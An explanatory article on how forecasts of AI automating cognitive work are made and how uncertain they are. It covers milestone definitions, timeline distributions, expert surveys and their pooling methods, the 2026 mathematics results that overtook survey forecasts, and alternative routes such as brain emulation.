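# How forecasts of when AI will automate cognitive work are made, and how uncertain they are

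## What is being forecast, and how to read a forecast

Cognitive work is work that a person can do entirely at a computer, or by thinking and talking to other people, without physical labour. Examples include programming, accounting, legal drafting and scientific research. Forecasters have tried for decades to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will automate it. They have surveyed experts, compared computers with the brain, looked up how often comparable breakthroughs happened, run forecasting tournaments, extrapolated from test results and, more recently, simulated AI research itself. Their predicted dates range from 2027 into the next century.

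Some of that spread arises because people are predicting dates for different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to definitions, but they add that people with similar training, working in the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

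The usual name for the target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is too vague to forecast a date for. It roughly means an AI that can do almost everything, but people differ on whether that includes plumbing, and on whether the AI has to match an average worker or the best one. The AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, safety researchers at Redwood Research tried to write a more exact definition so that the prediction could be checked against events.

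### Ability, cost and handover

Suppose a law firm pays a translator to put its contracts into German. Automating that job could mean that an AI can translate the contracts as well as the translator, that it can do so at a computing cost below the translator's fee, or that the firm has stopped sending contracts to the translator. Years can pass between these events. An AI may be able to do the work but need too much computing to be worth using, and a cheap, competent AI may go unused because of liability rules or habit. A forecast of 2028 and a forecast of 2038 may therefore be consistent, if the first dates the ability and the second dates the handover.

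Sarma and colleagues draw a similar line between capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Asking about these separately also helps to show where people disagree. *The AI expectations gap*, a survey by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues that Anthropic published in October 2026, found that over half of the company's own staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030. Only 5 percent of US workers expect that of their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups seem to differ mainly over what AI will be able to do, and much less over what would follow. The comparison is a bit unfair because staff at an AI company do a lot of programming, while many US workers do physical jobs.

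### Five milestones

High-Level Machine Intelligence (HLMI) and Full Automation of Labor (FAOL) are milestones used in surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". FAOL is achieved when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither milestone requires machines to have actually replaced workers.

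That instruction is easy to miss. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the wording excludes that requirement, and Grace and colleagues think some of their respondents may have made the same mistake. This could help explain why the respondents, in late 2023, put FAOL at 2116 and the nearly identical HLMI at 2047. Both milestones also cover much more than cognitive work, because "every task" includes physical tasks such as wiring a house. Machines that met the HLMI definition would be able to do all cognitive work, so the automation of cognitive work should come no later than HLMI and perhaps much earlier.

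HLMI has a second meaning in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey. There it stands for *human*-level machine intelligence, which machines reach when they can collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a lower bar because it doesn't require every task, and the definition does not mention cost. The survey used the older, stricter definition for a separate panel of respondents, so an "HLMI date" in this paper can refer to either event.

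The other three milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, and concern only cognitive work. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI that can replace the entire programming staff of a leading AI company. The test is a thought experiment in which the company has no human programmers and the AI runs on 5 percent of the company's computing power. The AI qualifies if the project moves as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI.

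A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also replace all the company's human researchers, including the best. This requires what the group calls research taste, which is skill in choosing research directions and experiments and in learning from the results. Using 1 percent of the company's computing power, a SAR must supply as much research taste as the whole research staff would if every member were as skilled as the top researcher. It must also qualify as an AC. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a SAR more strictly, as an AI that does the best researcher's job "but faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies". The December 2025 version no longer required the extra speed and number of copies (thirtyfold for each), so SAR dates forecast in early 2025 and in 2026 refer to different events.

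Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists at nearly every kind of cognitive work, and it comes closest to what most people would mean by the automation of cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's test is whether such a system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 percent of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power, which is a very generous allowance. TED-AI is therefore mostly a milestone of ability, and it could arrive while human staff were still cheaper for a lot of office work and before most employers had changed anything.

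### What happens to output when the humans leave

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast based on the computing power of the brain became one of the best known in the field, proposes a different measure in *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, April 2026). She asks how far output in a sector would fall if all the humans stopped working. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100 percent. Farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but these machines need people to run them, so food production would stop.

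Write Q(H, M) for a sector's output with both humans and machines at work, Q(0, M) for its output with the humans gone, and Q(H, 0) for its output with the machines gone. Cotra's three thresholds then come out as follows:

- Adequacy: Q(0, M) > 0. The machines alone produce something, however little.
- Parity: Q(0, M) > Q(H, 0). Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the humans.
- Supremacy: Q(0, M) > Q(H, M). Output rises when the humans go.

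The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra reckons that removing machinery from farming would cut yields by well over 90 percent, and removing people would cut them to zero. AI has already passed the point of supremacy in chess, because anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would leave humans out.

Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives the six milestones. AI production is the whole chain of chip factories, equipment makers and power plants that builds and runs AI systems. It involves physical work, so only the three research milestones concern cognitive work alone. In this scheme, the AC test is roughly parity for the programming department, because it compares AI alone with programmers alone.

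Precise definitions matter more as the forecast dates come closer. Cotra argues that, for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. In April 2026, Cotra's rough guesses were that AI would reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. "AI research automates itself" is therefore two years away or five, depending on the threshold. An earlier definition of Cotra's falls between parity and supremacy. It is met when the leading company dismisses its technical staff and progress slows by less than 25 percent, a figure Cotra calls "pretty arbitrary".

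The scheme's weakness is that nobody will run the experiment it relies on. Cotra concedes that adequacy could pass unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to AIs that can barely keep it going. Parity has a similar problem, because a company that depends on both its researchers and its AIs has no reason to stop using either. Forecasters will have to judge from indirect signs whether either milestone has been reached.

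### Reading a timeline distribution

With the milestone fixed, a careful forecaster gives a spread of probabilities over years, a timeline distribution. Here is an invented one:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 14% | 29% |
| 2029 | 12% | 41% |
| 2030 | 9% | 50% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 14% | 84% |
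| 2061–2100 | 8% | 92% |
| After 2100, or never | 8% | |

The right-hand column is the cumulative probability, a running total of the middle column. The median is the date when that total reaches 50 percent, here the end of 2030. The mode is the most likely year, here 2027. Both correctly summarize the same forecast, and a newspaper could report either. But a forecaster who names 2027 as the most likely year also thinks there is an 85 percent chance that 2027 will pass without the milestone.

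The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10 percent chance of arrival, and the 90th is the date by which they see a 90 percent chance. If the chance is spread evenly within each period, the 10th percentile falls around the start of September 2027 and the 90th at the end of 2090. The 10th is therefore a little over three years before the median, and the 90th is sixty years after it. Forecasts are normally lopsided in this way because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but can always take longer. A forecaster who gives some weight to "never", the bottom row, has no mean date. If that row is dropped, the mean of the rest is about 2038, seven years after the median.

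A distribution like this also shifts as time passes without the milestone. Suppose 2027 ends without it and the forecaster learns nothing else. The forecaster then has to rescale the remaining 85 percent of the probability to 100 percent. This moves the median almost four years later, to the autumn of 2034, even though the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything.

Journalists have confused these summaries in print. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of superhuman AI. In November they added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers then reported that the forecast had moved later, but they were comparing the old mode with the date that the group's new model produces when every input has its median value. That date can differ noticeably from the median of many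 simulated runs. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, corrects the newspapers and reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

Actual forecasts are lopsided in the same way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for an Automated Coder in August 2026:

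| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead give the same 10th percentile for the arrival of an Automated Coder, but their medians are fourteen months apart and their 90th percentiles almost twenty years apart. The three colleagues nearly agree on how soon it could arrive, but disagree much more about how long it might take if something goes wrong.

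In surveys, "median" can mean the year by which one expert sees a 50 percent chance, or the middle answer among all the experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked each expert for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI as the survey defined it, with a box for "never". For the 50 percent year, the middle answer was 2040, but the average was 2081 because a few people named years very far off (the form allowed years up to 5000). For the 90 percent year, the middle answer was 2075 and the average 2183. Grace and colleagues avoided choosing between the middle answer and the average year by collecting three pairs of year and probability from each person, fitting a smooth curve to them and averaging the curves.

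### Conditional forecasts

Many forecasts apply only under certain conditions. When Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), they told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". They did not include that sentence in their question about full automation of labor (FAOL). More recent forecasts often apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

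Making a forecast conditional on an assumption can change the probability a good deal. Suppose a forecaster thinks TED-AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown and a 20 percent chance if there is one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30 percent. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48 percent. The median date conditional on no slowdown is therefore before the end of 2028, while the unconditional median is after it.

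The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. It has since based its dates on development going as fast as is technically feasible. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post urges the industry to pause. If companies did pause and no SAR arrived in 2027, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met.

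Sarma and colleagues argue that attaching conditions to a forecast makes it useful to a government. An official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't judge whether a policy would change that chance, but can do so by comparing a forecast that assumes the policy with one that doesn't.

A forecast can also assume a particular technical route to general AI, such as scaling up today's neural networks or emulating a brain in software. General AI could arrive sooner by another route, so a date for one route is not necessarily the date for general AI. Forecasts for the scaling route often rely on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips provide ten times as much effective compute. The AI Futures Project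 points out that this gain depends on how ability is measured, because calculating it requires deciding when two systems are equally capable.

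## Asking experts, from early pronouncements to large surveys

The oldest way to forecast when AI will automate cognitive work is to ask the people who build it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted in the journal *Operations Research* that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first won a match against the reigning world chess champion in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. This is close to the modern definition of Full Automation of Labor (FAOL), which adds a condition about cost. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine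 before the end of the century. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

All of these were far too early. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined the track record of such predictions, using 257 that went back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The dates looked much the same whether they came from experts or non-experts, and recent ones resembled those that had already failed.

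Forecasts that always put a breakthrough twenty years away can come from sound reasoning. Someone who thinks that each year brings a 3.4 percent chance of a breakthrough will give a median of twenty years in 1960, and will give the same answer in 2010 if nothing has happened. It is more worrying that experts' forecasts didn't visibly differ from everyone else's, because this suggests that knowing the field didn't help.

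### The surveys

Surveys were supposed to improve on this by asking many people for probabilities. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people and got 170 answers. They approached people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked about a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". The largest group of replies came from participants in the conferences on general AI, who presumably thought it was worth working on.

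In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and four colleagues ran a survey that avoided this problem. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, whatever their interest in general AI, and 352 people replied. This was the first survey to use the strict, every-task definition of High-Level Machine Intelligence (HLMI).

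In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress*, asking when AI would be able to do 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, a lower bar than the 2016 survey had used. They also repeated the older, stricter question to people who had answered it in 2016. That group's pooled forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the change was small enough to be due to chance.

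AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when it widened the invitation from two publication venues to six.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 (most professions) | not asked |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 (90% of tasks) | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

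More than 1,000 researchers answered a further round of the survey in December 2024, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Grace promised the results in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's method, and AI Impacts released them in September 2026.

These samples are large, but the people in them chose to reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15 percent of those invited in 2023 had answered, and that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the invitation. Sarma and colleagues suspect a bias toward researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues checked for bias as far as they could and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is some reassurance about traits they could look up, such as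 where somebody works, but it can't rule out a difference in opinion between those who replied and those who didn't.

A survey's results depend on who answers it, because groups of researchers disagree. In all three AI Impacts surveys up to 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics among them more skeptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading AI companies. A survey of conference authors could therefore produce a different date if more of them worked at companies.

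### Two nearly identical questions, 69 years apart

The strangest result of the 2023 survey is the gap of more than sixty years between its dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). If machines can do every task, it's hard to see which occupation would be left. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so the result isn't a fluke of one sample.

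Nor is it a product of the statistics. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the middle responses:

| What respondents had to supply | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
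| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents in 2023 saw two equally strict definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe the gap as one between full automation and a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. That difference would explain a lot, but the second definition is Müller and Bostrom's, and nobody used it in 2023.

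Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. They point to the assumption of undisrupted science, which applied only to HLMI, and to a difference in the order of the questions. Respondents who were asked about FAOL first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too.

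The list of occupations seems the more likely cause of the later date. People who have just pictured the job that is hardest to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs, whereas "every task" brings nothing specific to mind. The later date isn't necessarily more accurate, because the list may have made people think harder or may only have made them focus on hard cases such as surgeons.

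Some indirect evidence supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gave a middle estimate of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for FAOL. But the calculation is crude. It assumes that researchers can estimate the remaining distance and that the speed of progress is constant, although 60 percent of the respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it.

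Articles that cite the 2023 survey rarely give the later date, the one for FAOL. Adamczewski looked at twenty such articles and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of the seven gave only the HLMI date.

### From three answers to a curve

The table of raw answers also shows a second framing effect. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and asked for the number of years until each. It gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The median time until a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 20 years in the first group and 40 in the second. After pooling, the figures were 17 and 34 years. The fixed-years version has produced later dates in every round since 2016.

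The form of the question also affects answers about narrower milestones. When respondents were asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50 percent. But about 85 percent of those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50 percent chose 2043 or earlier. Respondents may be basing their answers on the numbers in the question, which would mean that many had no settled opinion before they read it.

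To combine the two halves, an analyst has to turn each person's three points into a curve that gives a probability for every year. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, which can fit two points exactly but usually not three. They therefore chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which sometimes matched two of the answers and was far off the third. In one case Adamczewski describes, a respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in five thousand.

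Errors like that hardly affect the pooled forecast, which barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that run through all three points. Most of the original fits were decent, and averaging over hundreds of people left the bad ones with little effect.

### Pooling people who disagree

The next step is to merge the individual curves, and the result depends heavily on the method. For each calendar year, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities from people's curves. Averaging the years that people gave would have been useless, since in 2023 the mean answer for a 50 percent chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

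Averaging probabilities has its own weakness, because the average can barely change when one forecaster becomes far more confident that an event won't happen. If one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent, the arithmetic mean is 5.5 percent. If the first forecaster then lowers their estimate tenfold, to 0.1 percent, the mean only falls to 5.05 percent.

The geometric mean of odds treats the two cases very differently. It takes three steps:

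1. Turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). A chance of 1 percent becomes 1/99, or 0.0101, and 10 percent becomes 1/9, or 0.1111.
2. Multiply the odds and take the root, which for two forecasters is the square root. Here √(0.0101 × 0.1111) is 0.0335.
3. Turn the result back into a probability, odds/(1 + odds). This gives 3.2 percent.

If the first forecaster says 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, their odds drop to 0.0010 and the square root drops to 0.0105. This more confident forecast lowers the pooled probability by two thirds, to 1.0 percent.

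That is an improvement if the forecaster has good reasons for saying 0.1 percent, because the arithmetic mean throws that information away, but if people who give such answers are mostly overconfident, it is sensible to ignore them. In this survey the geometric mean is hardly usable without adjustment, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 100 percent. A single zero makes the result zero whatever the other forecasts are, and if someone else answered 100 percent, the result is undefined. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme forecasts first, and found that the ordinary average roughly matches a geometric mean with every forecast kept between 10 and 90 percent. That is a heavy cap, since half of the respondents were asked to name dates for exactly those two probabilities.

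Adamczewski preferred the median probability for each year but had very low confidence that it was better than the mean. The median conveniently gives the same curve whether it is taken over the probabilities for each year or over the years for each probability. It also gives a narrower forecast, because the respondents who gave forecasts for FAOL were divided. Their probabilities for 2100 formed one big cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. The doubters' low probabilities hold the mean down for centuries, and in Adamczewski's calculation it doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843. The median moves from the low cluster to the high one as soon as a majority of respondents are in the high one.

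Adamczewski then merged the answers on HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, reasoning that both concern the same event. The combined median curve reaches 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance of 1 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. Some of that spread comes from the wording, because the merged answers include the 69-year gap between the two questions. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion here undefined or unstable, instead of saying that the experts disagree.

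The narrow band around the curve in the published charts is a 95 percent confidence interval for the average and shows none of this. It is narrow because so many people replied. A band wide enough to hold 95 percent of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

### The missed mathematics forecast

No one can yet check the survey dates for HLMI or FAOL. But AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and events have already overtaken the forecast for one of them. That task was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In 2023 the researchers surveyed expected this to take 27 years, VentureBeat reported in *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. They expected theorems good enough to publish in a top journal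 to take 22 years. By December 2024 the median date for the open problem was about 2054, according to Todd, so it had not moved closer despite a year of rapid progress.

It happened 21 months later, in September 2026, when AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it among several long-standing problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI. Another was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which was resolved in November.

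A median of 2054 left only a small chance of what happened. Someone with a median 29 or 30 years away, who thought the event equally likely in each year if it hadn't happened yet, would have given about a 4 percent chance to the first 21 months. Todd, who follows AI progress for a living, had put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that on a 2025 expert panel, the most bullish quarter gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040, and the least bullish quarter gave 30 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who did predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

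On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to a large batch of open problems, which mathematicians might not have predicted if asked. The blog Proofs and Prompts collected responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote there that one result, a partial advance toward the Riemann hypothesis, had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favorite techniques used in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

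Todd says his own forecast missed because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, on which AI was already improving fast, and problems that need a new idea. Many of the researchers may have made the same assumption. Their dates suggest they thought solving famous open problems would be about the last thing a machine could do. In 2023 they expected a machine to solve one around 2050, three years *after* machines could do every human task. Taken literally, this makes no sense, because mathematics is one of those tasks. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so few can have noticed the contradiction.

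Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier even skeptical computer scientists would have treated AI solving a Millennium problem as the time to panic, and he objects to those who now choose a new test. On that view HLMI must be close, because the experts expected it at about the same time as a milestone that has already passed. But the experts could also have been wrong about the order. Proving a theorem takes no physical work and a computer can check the proof, while HLMI also includes physical tasks. This second reading fits the facts better, as machines have proved the Riemann hypothesis and still can't do every human task. It gives little reason to expect that cognitive work will be automated much later, though, since most of that work isn't physical either.

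Survey respondents haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. They were first asked about eighteen of the tasks in 2016, and by the 2022 and 2023 surveys the expected dates for fifteen of them had moved later, even though AI had improved a great deal in between.

### Comparing one survey with the next

Surveys are more useful for measuring how opinion changes than for predicting a date. If similar people are asked the same question a year later, most of the distortion from its wording should cancel out. Between 2022 and 2023 AI researchers changed their minds, moving the 50 percent date for HLMI thirteen years earlier and the date for FAOL forty-eight years earlier. Researchers from the four newly added venues answered much like those from the original two, so adding venues doesn't explain the shift. Even the 2023 respondents who were asked about fixed years, and who always give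 later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 for all respondents the year before.

But the experts revised their forecasts late. Between 2016 and 2022, language models went from a curiosity to writing passable essays, yet the forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year. The thirteen-year jump came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when people outside the field were also changing their minds. Surveys of this kind seem to reflect progress that researchers have already seen, and they give little warning of what comes next.

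It is also good evidence that there is no expert consensus. A government that plans around "experts expect 2047" relies on one of two wordings of the question and one way of averaging the answers. It also ignores how widely the answers varied, since a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 at under 1 percent and another quarter put it above 60 percent. Both published dates are probably too late for cognitive work alone, partly because they include physical tasks and partly because they come from a profession that, a year later, still expected a famous mathematical problem to remain unsolved until the 2050s.

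## Several routes to general AI, and what they do to the date

The surveys covered when machines would match human workers, but not how anyone would build them. There are several possible routes to general AI, and it arrives as soon as one of them works. By 2014 this had become a familiar argument for expecting general AI eventually, because if one route is blocked, another may still be open.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave two reasons to think that human-level AI is possible. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and a good enough emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. The first reason suggests building AI by emulating a brain, and the second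 suggests evolving it by variation and selection. Chalmers also listed machine learning and writing the program by hand, and thought there might be other routes. He thought only the hand-written program was unlikely to succeed.

Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no ordinary computer program can do what the brain does. Chalmers replied that both still treat the brain as a mechanism, so somebody could build a machine that works on the same principles, whatever they are. The argument from evolution is weaker, because intelligence may have needed a great deal of luck to evolve. Its evolution on Earth is poor evidence that the process was easy, since intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved.

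Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar list in its second chapter. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Katja Grace's summary of that chapter, concludes that having several possible paths makes it more likely that people will reach superintelligence by one of them. Bostrom also described the routes in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation, and acknowledged that nobody knew which would come first.

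Neither philosopher predicted an early date on this basis. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and would have been surprised to see it by 2040. He also pointed out that every route had proved harder than its pioneers expected.

### The routes in 2026

Machine learning, which needs a training method, data and a great many chips, is far ahead of the other routes. Systems built this way helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it. But researchers dispute whether today's neural networks can reach general AI.

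Engineers could also copy the brain's general principles without its biological detail. Bostrom listed some that were already known in 2014: the brain is a neural network, it learns from reward, and it processes sensory information in a hierarchy. Today's leading AI systems have all of these features, so this route has more or less merged with machine learning. It would become a separate route again if neuroscientists discovered a principle that engineers lack.

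A project that Stanford University announced in November 2026 might help them look. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, which it will collect from roughly 100 people over five years. One of the methods, functional MRI, measures blood flow and oxygen and can't pick out single neurons, so the "digital twin" would be a machine-learning model of brain activity, not a copy of anyone's brain.

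Simulating evolution would take an enormous amount of computing. A reader commenting on Grace's summary gave Bostrom's estimate as 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is one calculation per second kept up for a year. The reader estimated that $500 billion would buy about 10²⁰ of them. In 2026 a standard AI chip, Nvidia's H100, does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second and rents for around $2 an hour, so the same money buys about 3 × 10²² FLOPS-years. Even the low end of Bostrom's range is more than 30 million times that. Another reader objected that the estimate covers only the simulated neurons and leaves out the computing needed to test how well each creature does, which may be the larger part.

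The first reader suggested that gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by adjusting all their connections at once, could be ten orders of magnitude more efficient than blind mutation. But a search that relies on gradient descent is a form of machine learning, not a separate route to general AI. Evolutionary methods are now used mostly within machine learning. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models propose changes to computer programs and keeps the versions that score best.

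Enhancing human researchers would be an indirect route to general AI, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. Bostrom thought it perhaps the most attractive route, since more competent people would then oversee the arrival of machine intelligence. It is also slow, since a child whose parents selected an embryo for intelligence in 2026 would start a research career around 2050. Brain implants have so far let paralysed people control computers, but they don't make healthy researchers cleverer. Chalmers also counted tools that extend a person's mind, and by that definition the route is already in use, because AI researchers now use AI to write code. But those tools come from machine learning, so they are not much of a fallback if machine learning stalls.

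### How far brain emulation has come

Brain emulation is the route least like machine learning, because it requires no theory of intelligence. A team would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them under microscopes. Software would trace the wiring. The team would then add a model of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a large computer.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out a roadmap for emulating a brain and distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If a user asked the model about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably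 make one up. An emulation of the writer would have the memory, or report that it was gone.

Their survey of the field in late 2025 found complete wiring maps only for very small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten individuals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
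| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are bigger and harder to trace. In the human sample, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

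However, a wiring map isn't enough for emulation. Biologists have had one for the worm since 1986, but nobody has faithfully emulated the animal. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* names BAAIWorm as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism. BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's basic movements but can't learn, because the strengths of its connections are fixed.

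In a living brain those strengths change over minutes and hours, and connections form and disappear over days. To emulate this, neuroscientists would have to know the rules by which each type of neuron changes. The microscopes that resolve single synapses destroy the tissue, so they can't show the same synapse before and after it changes. The memo suggests that an emulation without these rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That would be a great scientific achievement, but the emulation couldn't do an office job because it wouldn't remember what it had done a few hours earlier.

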